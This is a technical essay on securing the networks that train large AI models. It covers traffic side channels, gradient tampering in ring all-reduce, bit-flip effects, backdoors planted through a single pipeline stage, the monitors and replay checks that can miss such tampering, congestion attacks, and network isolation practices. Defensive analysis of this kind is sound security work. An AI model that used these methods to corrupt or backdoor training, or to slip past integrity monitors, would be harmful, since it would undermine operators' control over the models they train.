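Encryption would hide the weights, gradients and activations, but not how much data the machines send or when. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that engineers can calculate a job's traffic exactly from the model's structure and how they have split it, without running the job. An attacker could try to reverse the calculation and work out the model's size from the traffic. In the first section's example, each of eight GPUs sends 448 megabytes per all-reduce. Each GPU in a ring of eight sends 1.75 times the size of the gradients, so the gradients total 256 megabytes. At 2 bytes per number, the model has 128 million weights.

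An attacker would first have to find out how the job is split. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is possible on production training clusters. The tool is meant to help cloud providers diagnose slow jobs when customers keep their settings private. It combines a map of which GPUs are in which machine with records from the switches. These records list each transfer's start time, duration, size and the addresses it connected, but not its contents.

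The tool first groups GPUs that communicate with each other, because GPUs in different jobs don't. It then looks for the pauses between training steps. It classifies two GPUs as neighbours in a pipeline if all the transfers between them within a step are the same size, and as data parallel if the sizes vary. With one minute of records, it identified the jobs and their parallelism with 100% accuracy and reconstructed the timing of training steps to within 0.3%.

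An attacker would probably do worse than Jiang and colleagues, who had records from the whole network. They also had the map, which they needed because tensor-parallel traffic never reaches a switch. Someone who controlled one switch would see only part of each job. They could learn things like the size of a competitor's model or its training speed, but this information is worth much less than the weights.

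Traffic inside a machine can also leak information. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink on two machines with eight GPUs each. It assumed that the attacker and the victim use different GPUs in the same machine but share the links between them. The attacker either keeps sending data and measures how much the victim's traffic slows those transfers, or reads NVIDIA's performance counters, some of which include other users' traffic.

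They could use the counters to tell which of 18 scientific and machine learning programs the victim was running. Their classifier's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was as high as 97.78%. They also found leakage on Google's cloud between separate virtual machines whose GPUs were still physically linked. The attacker could install an older driver there that left the counters accessible.

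The attack identifies which program from a known list is running, but does not recover the program's data. Zhang and colleagues used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left newer links and NVIDIA's NVLink switches for later work. The attacker also needs a GPU in the same machine as the victim, or one linked to it, which is unlikely when a large training job takes whole machines.

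## What an attacker on the training network could change or stop

An attacker who can send traffic as well as read it could alter the numbers that ranks exchange, join or break up the group of ranks, or slow the job until it is useless. Published tests on anything close to training traffic cover only slowing the job. The evidence for the other attacks comes from arithmetic, research on malicious participants, and faulty hardware that produces wrong numbers.

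### Changing a sum shared by 1,024 replicas

Suppose 1,024 replicas of a model train with ordinary data parallelism and combine their gradients in one ring. For a particular weight, every replica computes a gradient of 0.01. The gradients sum to 10.24, and each replica divides the sum by 1,024 to get the average. An attacker adds 1 to the sum as it passes around the ring.

| When the attacker adds 1 | Sum the replicas receive | Average | Do the copies still match? |
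|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.24 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| While the ranks are adding | 11.24 on all 1,024 | 0.0110 | Yes |
| Halfway through passing on the finished sum | 11.24 on 512, 10.24 on 512 | 0.0110 or 0.0100 | No |

As in the first section's ring, a change made while the replicas' contributions are being added reaches every replica, so comparing replicas doesn't reveal it. Averaging over 1,024 replicas also makes the change much smaller. The attacker added a hundred times as much as any one replica contributed, but the average rose by less than 10%.

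If an attacker changes the finished sum while the ranks are passing it on, the change reaches only the ranks further along the ring. The ranks then hold two different versions of the model. Later all-reduces don't correct the difference, because they synchronise the gradients and not the weights. An operator could find the mismatch many steps later by comparing a short fingerprint of the weights across replicas.

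Dilution does not protect much, because all-reduce does not limit the size of a number. An attacker who wanted to reverse the average could subtract 20.48 instead of adding 1. Sometimes changing one bit is enough. Many jobs store gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j). For the highest bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2^128, which turns 0.001 into about 3.4 × 10^35.

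An attacker on a single link can also access most of the gradient. The ring cuts the gradient into 1,024 pieces, each starting at a different rank, and 1,023 of them cross each link while the ranks sum them. On a real machine with eight network cards, several rings would each carry part of the gradient, so an in-path attacker on one cable could probably alter about an eighth of it.

In the simplest kind of fully sharded training, each rank stores and updates only its own piece of the weights, so a forged gradient changes the only stored copy of a weight and there is no other copy to compare it with. Altering a weight in transit does less lasting harm, because the ranks that receive it use the wrong value for one pass and then discard it, while the rank that stores the weight still has the correct value.

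### What gradient clipping does to a large change

Training software usually uses *gradient clipping* to limit how far one update can move the model. It computes the *norm* of the gradient (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and, if the norm exceeds a threshold, multiplies every entry by the same factor to bring the norm down to that threshold.

Suppose the software clips gradients to a maximum norm of 1, the true norm is 0.5, and an attacker has raised one entry of the averaged gradient by 1,000. The norm is now about 1,000, so the software multiplies every entry by about 0.001. The attacker's entry becomes about 1, and all the other entries together have a norm of about 0.0005. Clipping has prevented a giant step, but the remaining step changes almost nothing except the weight the attacker picked. Losing one step of learning hardly matters in a long run. If this happened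 at every step, the model would stop learning.

If the attacker makes a gradient entry so large that its square is too big for the number format, the norm becomes infinite, the clipping factor becomes zero and the step does nothing. If the attacker turns an entry into NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result), the norm is NaN too, and multiplying by the clipping factor spreads NaN to every weight unless the software detects it and skips the step.

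Gradient clipping forces an attacker to act repeatedly, but it doesn't affect changes small enough to stay under the threshold. It also makes tampering easier to find when it causes replicas to receive different sums. Those replicas compute different norms, so when clipping applies, they scale their gradients by different factors and all their weights diverge, not just the one the attacker changed.

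### What faulty hardware shows about wrong numbers

Wrong numbers also get into training without an attacker when hardware produces an incorrect result and doesn't report an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. The all-reduce adds up whatever it receives, whether the error comes from a faulty GPU or an attacker, so these faults give some idea of what tampering would do. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini (both cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

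Ma and colleagues trained the same models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm. The training loss, the measure of the model's error that engineers watch, was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, although the weights slowly drifted apart. This drift was mostly harmless, since models fine-tuned on faulty machines disagreed with the model fine-tuned on a healthy machine no more than another healthy-machine model did after training on the same data in a different order.

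The one exception was a machine where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task. The finished model scored 0%, compared with 91% for the healthy one. Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty machine, so no healthy replicas diluted the errors. The same fault should usually matter much less in a ring of 1,024.

Other studies also found that the loss is an unreliable sign of corruption. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. At first the loss differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the loss often looks normal while corruption continues, though the same class of fault can also make training diverge sharply.

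An error's immediate effect on the loss is also a poor predictor of its eventual harm. Xia and colleagues flipped bits in two small models, with 124 and 135 million weights. Errors in the calculations that decide which tokens attend to which barely moved the loss at the time, yet left the largest deviation at the end. Because these errors occur inside a layer, an attacker on the training fabric could rarely cause them directly. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded. Errors in the backward pass were about equally harmful wherever they occurred.

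Engineers find these faults by doing calculations twice. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that ByteDance ran for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS compares the results of calculations that training already repeats to save memory, and adds checksums to some others. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had shown up as a training failure. It slowed training by 0.86%.

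AEGIS would probably miss a gradient altered on the network, because it checks whether each GPU calculated correctly from the inputs it had, and every GPU would have done so. Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from communication and suggest that error checks on the links are the reason. Those checks catch accidental errors but not forgeries, so the finding doesn't show that the network is safe from tampering.

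Replaying a suspicious step is more promising. Zheng and colleagues describe SDCHunter, which reruns part of a job from a saved checkpoint on two groups of machines, gives both the same data and compares fingerprints of their results. ByteDance has used it to resolve 40 incidents. If an attacker had stopped interfering by the time of the rerun, the two groups would agree. The tampering would show up only if someone had kept fingerprints from the original run and the job was deterministic, giving exactly the same result each time. Jobs often aren't deterministic. For example, a failed network card can make NCCL add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. ByteDance's engineers made their training deterministic, which slowed it by less than 0.01%.

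Even a visible effect might not lead anyone to suspect an attack. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually blame the software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that isn't there. In one case, a defective GPU caused a loss spike in at least six of ten runs from the same checkpoint, at varying steps. Occasional tampering with the traffic would produce much the same pattern.

### Damage compared with a hidden behaviour

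A damaged run only delays the operator, who can return to an earlier checkpoint. A *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, is potentially much worse because the model passes ordinary tests and the operator releases it.

Most research on poisoned gradients concerns federated learning, where a malicious participant controls its whole update. The usual defence is to replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to outliers, such as the median. In the first section's ring, the four gradients for the first weight were 1, 4, 2 and 3. If the last rank sends 300 instead of 3, the average rises from 2.5 to 76.75, but the median rises only from 2.5 to 3. This defence requires each contribution separately, so a cluster that uses a ring all-reduce can't simply adopt it.

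*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an attack on a training cluster. The experiment split a Llama model with 1 billion weights into four pipeline stages, as volunteers might do to share a fine-tuning job over the internet. The attacker controlled only the second stage and never saw the model's input or output text. The finished model learned its intended task about as well as it did without the attack, but it responded safely to only 6% of harmful requests containing the trigger word, compared with 80% for a model trained without the attack. After a further round of safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of such requests. A backdoor inserted all at once at the start did not survive that round.

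So a partial view of the model can be enough, at least for a small model whose starting weights the attacker knows. But this attacker edited its own stage's weights directly, while someone on the network has to work through gradients. They would need the current weights to calculate which gradients teach the behaviour, and they would have to alter many entries consistently, at line speed, over many steps. An in-path attacker on a fully sharded job, who can also read the weights, could conceivably do this, but a remote administrator who has to guess sequence numbers almost certainly could not. Random or crude damage has none of these requirements, so it is the far more plausible result of tampering in transit.

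Monitoring helps the defender a little. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) place trusted machines between pipeline stages to compare each worker's activations and gradients with a running average. They tested more than 75 attack set-ups, on models of up to 4 billion weights and with up to 176 workers. The method caught the most damaging attacks most reliably but could miss weak ones. They argue that the attacks it misses have a negligible effect on whether training converges. That is reassuring about sabotage, but the attacks they tested aimed to disrupt training, whereas a backdoor is designed not to affect convergence.

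### Premise 2 and integrity

Premise 2 was that an attacker who already controls a trusted machine gains little more from the network. This holds up well for attacks that alter the model within a single job. In data parallelism, a compromised rank can falsify both its own gradients and the other ranks' partial sums as they pass through it on the ring. It can therefore do everything an in-path attacker on that link could do, without needing any flaw in the network. Encryption and authentication would not stop it, because it has the right keys.

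In pipeline parallelism, a compromised rank directly controls only its own layers, but Ersoy and colleagues' result suggests that controlling one stage may be enough. Machines can also spread the damage by sharing their results. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a system in which each machine averages its neighbours' adapters (small sets of extra weights) into its own. An honest machine that averages in a backdoored adapter passes part of the backdoor on in the next round. In an ordinary all-reduce, a false value reaches every participating machine within the same step.

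An intruder who controls one machine can still use the network to hide the source of an attack and to reach other jobs. When a compromised rank sends false gradients, replaying its work on another machine can expose it. If the intruder instead forges packets between two other machines, as NeVerMore's tools did on storage traffic, the evidence points to those machines. The intruder may also hold a machine in an unimportant job and want to interfere with an important one on the same fabric. Premise 2 does not cover this case, in which the network trusts the intruder's machine but the machine is not part of the targeted job.

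The best-known accusation of sabotage in AI training involved an insider. In October 2024, the BBC reported that ByteDance had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The company denied reports that the damage exceeded $10 million and involved thousands of GPUs, and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November, Reuters reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had manipulated code and made unauthorised changes. Nobody reported forged packets or any other attack on the training fabric.

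If the allegation is right, the case supports premise 2, since a person with ordinary access to the code did not need to attack the network. But it only weakly supports leaving the network open, because it also shows that some people inside the trusted group have a motive for sabotage, and premise 1 depends on none of them having one.

### Joining or breaking up the group

An outsider who joins as a rank has the same power over the sum as a compromised rank. The start-up checks are weak, as earlier sections described, and the main obstacle is timing. An NCCL group's membership is fixed once the group is running, so an impostor has to join during bootstrap, before the real rank does. The real rank would then fail to join, and someone would probably investigate why.

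However, restarts would give an impostor many chances. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs. If every failure led to a restart, the bootstrap phase would run eight or nine times a day. An attacker who could make one machine drop out would not have to wait for a hardware failure.

An attacker can break up the group more easily than join it. An all-reduce needs every rank, so if one connection closes, the operation cannot finish and the job normally has to go back to its last checkpoint. Any forged packet that makes a network card report an error might be enough to cause this. One extra failure a day would be hard to notice among eight or nine, particularly if the machine then passed its tests. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance recorded 6,096 errors without an explicit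 cause on its GPU clusters in three months.

### One slow rank holds up the rest

An attacker can slow a whole training job by delaying one rank's traffic, without breaking any connection. In a ring, a rank cannot pass on a number that it hasn't received, and no rank can start the next step until it has the finished sums, so the job runs at the speed of its slowest rank. If 1,023 ranks need 10 seconds for a step and one needs 11, every step takes 11. Over a run of 54 days, the length of Llama 3's training, that would add more than five days.

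Small slowdowns are also easy to overlook. *GUARD*, which describes a system for finding slow machines, notes that standard health checks, including NCCL's own tests, mainly test whether a machine works correctly and often miss one that is only slow.

The forged congestion notices in NeVerMore slowed one chosen connection almost to a standstill. LoRDMA, an attack devised by Wang and colleagues, slows many connections at once with genuine traffic. It exploits two mechanisms that RoCE networks use to avoid losing packets. The first is priority flow control, in which a switch whose queue is filling up sends a pause message to the neighbouring devices that feed it. The second is the end-to-end congestion marking that NeVerMore's forged notices exploited. The pause takes effect within microseconds, while marking takes tens of microseconds or more to slow a sender down.

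The attack uses this difference in speed:

1. Several machines under the attacker's control send a short burst to the same switch port, and its queue fills up.
2. The switch tells its neighbours to pause.
3. Queues build up in the neighbouring switches, and these contain packets bound for entirely different places.
4. The neighbours mark those packets, and their senders slow down, although they share no link with the burst.

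Senders slow down much faster than they recover. In simulation, a 1-millisecond burst of traffic cut a 100-gigabit connection to zero, and the connection took about 60 milliseconds to return to full speed. Repeating the burst every 60 milliseconds would halve the connection's average speed, while each attacking machine would send only about 1.6 gigabits per second on average. In a larger simulation, attackers on about 2% of the machines slowed nearly every connection to some extent.

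Wang and colleagues also tested LoRDMA on a real cluster of eight servers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, with the company's permission. The victims ran NCCL Tests, a benchmark for collective operations, while three attacking machines sent 10-millisecond bursts of traffic every 110 milliseconds. The benchmark's speed fell least, by 18.23%, for an operation in which every rank sends different data to every other, and most, by 56.12%, for all-gather. The paper lists one machine as both attacker and victim. If that is correct, some of the loss may come from the two roles sharing that machine's network card.

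A benchmark that only communicates shows the worst case, because training overlaps much of its communication with calculation. An all-gather takes about 2.3 times as long when its speed falls by 56%. If the ranks normally spent a fifth of each step waiting for the network, and that wait grew by the same factor, the step would take about 26% longer. The cluster was also small, with one GPU per server and 100-gigabit cards. The result applies only to RoCE, because InfiniBand prevents packet loss in a different way.

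An ordinary user may be able to do something similar with less effort. RDMA cards let each new connection start at full speed and slow it down only after the network reports congestion. Snyder, Lebeck and Zhuo show in *RDMA Congestion Control* that a sender can exploit this by splitting its data over many connections, or by switching to a new one before the report arrives. On a test cluster of six servers, the attacker took up to 72% of a link that it should have shared equally. In a simulated data centre, the slowest 1% of small transfers normally took about 20 times as long as they would on an empty network, and about 140 times as long under the attack. Gradients travel in large transfers, so the attack would probably slow them less.

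Both attacks help an intruder whose machine belongs to a different job but shares the switches. An intruder who already has a machine in the job gains nothing from them, because that machine can delay the whole job by pausing. Checking who sent each packet would not stop either attack, because the intruder is entitled to send every one. The operator would have to limit how much one job's traffic can affect another's.

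## Why training networks are rarely divided internally

Premise 1 of the case for leaving the checks out was that only trusted machines can reach a training job's services. An operator can work towards this by separating the training fabric from the outside world, and can also divide the fabric itself so that each machine reaches only the machines it works with. Operators normally separate the fabric from the outside, but internal division seems to be uncommon except in clouds that rent parts of one fabric to different customers.

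*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) mentions a Meta cluster of 24,000 GPUs, which is 3,000 machines at eight GPUs per machine. A job with 128 GPUs occupies 16 machines, each of which needs to reach the other 15. On an undivided network, an intruder who takes over one of these machines can reach all 2,999 others in the cluster.

### Tools for dividing a network

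A physically separate training fabric has its own cables and switches, so a packet can reach it from the host network only through a machine connected to both. Every training machine is connected to both, so the separation protects the fabric only until an intruder controls one of them. Physical separation is also impractical for separating jobs from each other, because someone would have to recable the cluster whenever a job ended.

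A *VLAN* (virtual local area network) divides an Ethernet network into groups by label. The administrator assigns each switch port to a VLAN, and the switch delivers packets only within that VLAN unless a router connects it to another. The 12-bit label allows 4,094 VLANs. An *overlay* such as VXLAN wraps each packet in another packet with a 24-bit label, which allows about 16 million groups.

An *access list* is a set of rules in a switch that allows or blocks packets by address and port number. RoCE connections all use the same destination port, so the rules have to separate them by address. Firewall software on each machine can close TCP ports to the host network, and vLLM's developers advise operators to block every incoming connection except those from users. But such software runs in the kernel, so it can't filter RDMA traffic, which bypasses the kernel.

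InfiniBand has *partition keys*, 16-bit values in which 15 bits name the group and one bit marks a port as a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with everyone in the group, but limited members only with full members. The subnet manager writes a list of permitted keys into each card. A program selects a key by its position in the list, so an ordinary user can't invent one. The receiving card discards packets whose key doesn't match, and switches can make the same check.

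Limited membership would suit the ByteDance parameter-server system that Huang and colleagues describe, if it ran on InfiniBand instead of RoCE. Its 346 workers exchange weights with 124 servers and have no obvious need to contact each other. If the servers were full members and the workers limited ones, an intruder on one worker could reach the servers but not the other workers.

Operators have to set up partitions themselves. OpenSM, a widely used subnet manager, makes every port a full member of a single partition if it finds no partition file.

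Network-card virtualization separates users within one machine. VMware lists three ways to give a virtual machine RDMA: DirectPath I/O assigns it a whole card, SR-IOV makes one card appear as several, and paravirtualized RDMA gives it a card simulated in software. Giving each virtual machine its own address blocks NeVerMore's local-user attack.

| Tool | Who configures it | Who could undo it | Which attackers it stops |
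|---|---|---|---|
| Separate physical network | Engineers who cable the cluster | Anyone who controls a machine on both networks | Host-network attackers, until they take over such a machine |
| VLAN or overlay | Network administrator or cloud provider | Anyone who controls the switches, or the machine that adds the labels | Remote administrators in another group |
| Access list | Network administrator | Anyone who controls the switch | Remote administrators and host-network attackers whose addresses the rules exclude |
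| Partition key | Operator of the subnet manager | Anyone who controls the subnet manager | Remote administrators in another partition |
| Card virtualization | Administrator of the physical machine | The same administrator | Local users in another virtual machine |

Partition keys have a further weakness if the operator leaves InfiniBand's management key at its default of 0. An administrator of one machine could then probably change the list of partition keys on that machine's network card, much as the attackers in NeVerMore changed a card's address. A switch that checked partition keys would block the resulting packets, unless the administrator could reconfigure the switch in the same way.

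None of these tools stops an in-path attacker, who can read the labels and everything else that crosses the switch. Labels also don't reserve capacity, so two groups that share a link can still slow each other down.

Vendors sometimes use "isolation" to mean solving this capacity problem. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) presents an NVIDIA test in which a second job joined a fabric that was already training a language model. The model's step time rose from 17.2 to 23.1 on ordinary equipment and stayed at 13.9 on NVIDIA's. This is useful for keeping one job's traffic from slowing another, but the test does not show that either job was prevented from sending packets to the other.

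### Where operators draw the lines

According to Gangidi and colleagues, Meta separated the training fabric from the host network because it expected the two to evolve independently, their traffic has conflicting requirements, and RDMA is sensitive to delay and so suits a physically separate network. None of these reasons is about security, although the separation helps keep outsiders away.

Inside the fabric, Meta aimed for a fast connection between "any two GPUs in the cluster, regardless of their physical location". The fabric has parts called AI zones, with less capacity between zones than within them, so the job scheduler tries to place each job where little of its traffic will cross between zones. A forged packet would cross a zone boundary as easily as a genuine one, because the boundary only limits capacity.

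Many unrelated jobs probably share this fabric. Gangidi and colleagues sampled about 30,000 training jobs of up to 128 GPUs from the last quarter of 2023, and most of these jobs used whole machines. A cluster of 3,000 machines could run almost 190 jobs at once if each used 16 machines. Meta may well have access lists that it has not described, so the published design is only weak evidence that nothing separates these jobs.

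NVIDIA's reference design for 576 machines also divides the network by function rather than by job, which fits a design for a single organisation. Burstein describes training as one large job with a "minimal interface with the outside world". The hardware could support finer divisions. Burstein lists multitenancy, the separation of different customers' traffic, among the features that the ConnectX-8 card provides at full speed.

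Government guidance for supercomputers takes a similar approach. In *High-Performance Computing Security*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) divide a system into four zones, for login, management, storage and computing. They "highly recommend" several physical networks because these keep each kind of traffic separate and leave administrators a way in when one network fails. But their user network includes both the login machines and the compute machines, so that people can log into the machines running their jobs. A host-network attacker on a login machine may therefore be able to reach a port that a job opens.

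Guo and colleagues also warn that administrator rights on one compute machine may amount to administrator rights on every machine in the system, depending on how the operator has configured it. They list several users sharing compute machines as a major threat. They say the computing zone can be divided by running jobs in virtual machines and having software create a separate network zone for each job. This would give finer boundaries than a traditional supercomputer has, but they present it as a variant and do not recommend it for every system.

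NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft that adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to supercomputers, treats connections that a user's job opens between its processes on different machines as "authorized internal connections". Users may log into only the machines the scheduler has assigned to them. The draft also suggests that operators consider separating programs and projects, and that a system with several tenants may need its own set of controls. But it adds no advice to the general control on network boundaries, so it gives no guidance on where to put a boundary inside the computing zone.

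The draft also concedes that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time" and offers private, non-routable networks as a substitute. A non-routable network blocks traffic from the internet but does not separate two jobs on it. The final version, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), adapts 60 controls, the same number as the draft.

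Some supercomputers do isolate jobs from each other. On Slingshot, a network made by HPE, the Slurm scheduler can give each job its own virtual network number, and the network cards connect only processes that share a number.

Public clouds are the clearest exception. Their customers are strangers to each other and may have full administrator rights on the machines they rent, so the provider can't rely on those machines to keep customers apart. Oracle's switches restrict each authenticated machine to its own cluster. Microsoft's Azure uses partition keys to separate customers on InfiniBand. Amazon's AWS tells users of EFA, its network adapter for machine learning, to put their machines in a group that allows all traffic between its members.

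As the EFA instruction shows, cloud isolation usually separates one customer from another but leaves each customer's own cluster undivided. AWS's *Infrastructure protection* recommends putting the login machines, the machine that manages the cluster and the compute machines in different network layers, which again divides the cluster by function. A company that runs many jobs on one large rented cluster has to separate those jobs itself.

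Leading AI laboratories publish almost nothing about their internal networks. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker could give only a personal estimate of the laboratories' security because they do not disclose it. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. If so, a thief could take weights from some laboratories more easily through those devices than through the training fabric.

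Internal division is therefore plausibly rare in clusters that belong to one organisation, though the evidence is mostly that published designs don't mention it. It is not rare in multi-tenant clouds, at least at the boundary between customers.

### The reasons for leaving the fabric undivided

#### Any machine may need to reach any other

Over the life of a cluster, any GPU may need to communicate with any other, but during a single job each GPU communicates with relatively few. Gangidi and colleagues measured production jobs on 128 GPUs and found an average of four queue pairs per GPU for all-reduce and all-gather, so each GPU had on average at most about four partners on the fabric. For all-to-all, in which every rank sends data to every other, the average was 15, which is consistent with one partner in each of the job's other 15 machines. The number of partners doesn't grow much in larger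 jobs, because engineers split them along several dimensions. The biggest collective operations involve only hundreds of GPUs, even when the job has tens of thousands.

An operator could therefore draw a boundary around each job without blocking any traffic the job needs. Boundaries between machines within a job would be harder to draw, because which machines communicate depends on how engineers split the model and which algorithm NCCL selects.

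#### Jobs move

The boundaries would have to change whenever a job starts, ends or replaces a broken machine. Updating them by hand would be impractical, but the scheduler already tracks which machines belong to which job. Meta's scheduler also has a record of each machine's position in the network, which it uses to assign rank numbers. A scheduler can set the boundaries too, as Slurm does on Slingshot networks.

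Changing the network's internal boundaries at every restart would lose the job little time. A job on 16,000 GPUs restarts an estimated eight or nine times a day, as described in an earlier section. If each change took 30 seconds and nothing else could happen meanwhile, the job would lose about 0.3% of its time.

The more serious objection is that the scheduler would become a security component, because whoever took it over could change every network boundary. But an attacker who controls the scheduler can usually start jobs on any machine already.

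#### Switch tables are limited

A switch stores its access rules in fast memory that typically has room for thousands of entries. Suppose a switch connects 64 network cards that all belong to a job on 16,000 GPUs, with one card per GPU. If the switch listed every permitted pair of addresses, it would need 64 × 15,999 rules, or about a million. With VLANs or partition keys, it needs only one label for each of the 64 ports.

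Table size is therefore a good reason to avoid access lists that name every machine, but a weak reason to avoid labels. Giving each job a contiguous range of addresses would also shorten the lists, though this becomes difficult after a few weeks of jobs starting and finishing, when the free machines are scattered around the cluster.

#### Extra hops cost time

Sending fabric traffic through a separate firewall would be unworkable. At 400 gigabits per second each, 24,000 cards can send 9.6 petabits per second, far more than any firewall could inspect. The delay would matter too, because a round trip on an NVIDIA fabric takes only 5 to 10 microseconds, according to Burstein. If a firewall added 10 microseconds to each message, the 30 rounds of an all-reduce in a ring of 16 machines would take 0.3 milliseconds longer.

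VLANs and partition keys don't require an extra hop. The switch or card compares the label while already processing the packet, so the delay should be negligible. Overlays add bytes to every packet and may slow a card that has to wrap packets in software, but current cards do this in hardware.

#### A mistake can stall an expensive run

A rule that wrongly blocks one connection can stop a whole training job. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, an hour's delay on 16,000 GPUs costs $32,000. An error in the subnet manager's partition file could affect every job on the fabric.

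This is probably the strongest of the five reasons, because the loss is immediate and visible, while the benefit is protection against an attack that may never come. But it applies mostly to changes made during a run. If an operator sets the boundary before the job starts, a machine left out by mistake will be noticed when the ranks first try to connect, and fixing the mistake then wastes little work. Mistakes are also less likely with one boundary per job than with thousands of rules about individual machines.

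Job size might explain more than any of the five considerations above. If one job fills the cluster, there are no other jobs to separate it from, so operators who design a network for a single huge run gain little by dividing it by job. Smaller jobs may later run on the same undivided network.

### Premise 1 and the break-ins of 2020

In May 2020, supercomputing centres in several European countries closed their machines to users after break-ins. One was the University of Edinburgh, which hosted ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, and had to replace all ARCHER users' passwords and SSH keys (files that let people log in remotely without a password). The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, reported that attackers were using stolen SSH credentials to move from one centre to another. At least one group was mining cryptocurrency on the machines. Malware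 found at some centres also gave the intruders administrator rights.

The outer boundary did not stop the intruders, because they entered through the login machines with real users' credentials. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so a key stolen at one could also give access to another. Supercomputers often attach login machines to the fast network so that users can reach the shared files, and an intruder with administrator rights on a machine attached to that network is a remote administrator.

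The break-ins show that outsiders can get this far, and did so at many well-run centres within weeks. They provide little evidence about the fabrics, because no public account seems to describe forged RDMA packets or intercepted traffic between jobs, and miners had no use for either. The centres were also academic, with thousands of outside users, whereas an AI company's cluster has fewer users and probably better-protected accounts.

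Attackers have also exploited Ray, which is closer to AI. Ray distributes Python work, including training, over many machines, and by default it accepted jobs from anyone who could reach its control port. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting Ray clusters exposed to the internet for about seven months. Ray's developers disputed that this default was a flaw. They argued, much as PyTorch's developers did about RPC, that Ray belongs inside a controlled network. In late 2025, Oligo described another campaign in which attackers used Ray's scheduling to spread to machines not exposed to the internet.

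Premise 1 failed in these attacks because operators put the port on the open internet. Anyone who did the same with TCPStore or PyTorch's RPC would be similarly exposed. But Ray's control port is on the host network, and the attacks did not involve RDMA.

How well premise 1 holds therefore depends on the cluster. It is most credible where one job fills a dedicated fabric and few people can log in. On a fabric that many teams share without internal boundaries, it holds only if every machine counts as trusted for every job, and one stolen account can then undermine it for all of them. In a multi-tenant cloud, it depends on the provider's switches and network cards. TCPStore also listens on the host network, so the premise does not cover it in any of these cases unless the operator closes that port too.

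### What the highest security levels require

The American research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Level five is meant to withstand the most capable states. At that level, weights that are not serving users stay on a completely isolated network, with strict limits on external connections and on how much data even authorised people can carry out. RAND judged this level unachievable in 2024. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for level three would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would stop the strongest states.

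Completely isolating a network still creates only an outer boundary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns RAND's fifth level into detailed requirements, also calls for internal division. Its design, summarised in *Security Architecture Overview*, starts with a network that has no outside connection. Within it, *weight enclaves* hold every system with direct access to the protected weights, including the systems that train the model. Research experiments by AI models run outside the enclaves, and only tested and signed code can run inside them.

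Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights takes a long time even if every other measure fails. The overview gives no figure, but at a limit of, say, 10 kilobytes per second, the 140-gigabyte model from an earlier section would take about 162 days to leak out, compared with a third of a second to enter one training machine over the fabric.

This division is by sensitivity, so two jobs that both use protected weights could share an enclave. Inside the enclave, the design relies on signed code and encryption between accelerators. The standard builds on the same NIST catalogue as the supercomputing overlay but assumes a much stronger attacker. The overlay's draft accepted unencrypted internal traffic.

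The enclaves would also restrict how companies train. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer above the speed limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Meta (2026), by contrast, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several data centres and regions. The overview acknowledges that training across sites may be infeasible under its rules. It suggests, as speculation, that companies could carry gradients between reinforcement learning sites once a day on physical media.

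## Why RDMA traffic is rarely monitored

If an operator can't keep every intruder off the training fabric, it needs a way to detect those who get in. Operators monitor these networks closely, but the systems they have described publicly mostly look for slow links and failing hardware. This is partly because RDMA traffic bypasses the places where security software normally runs.

### What kernel bypass hides

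Ordinary monitoring works because the operating system tracks each connection, a firewall can block it, and a sensor can copy its packets. The first two depend on the kernel, which handles every TCP message and can log the program, destination and size. An RDMA program puts its requests directly into the network card's queue, so the kernel can neither log nor block its messages. The card can report when it has finished with a message, but Yang and colleagues explain that this is optional, and the report goes to the program.

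The kernel takes part during setup, when a program registers memory or creates a queue pair. A kernel log could therefore record that the program opened a connection, but not how much data it sent.

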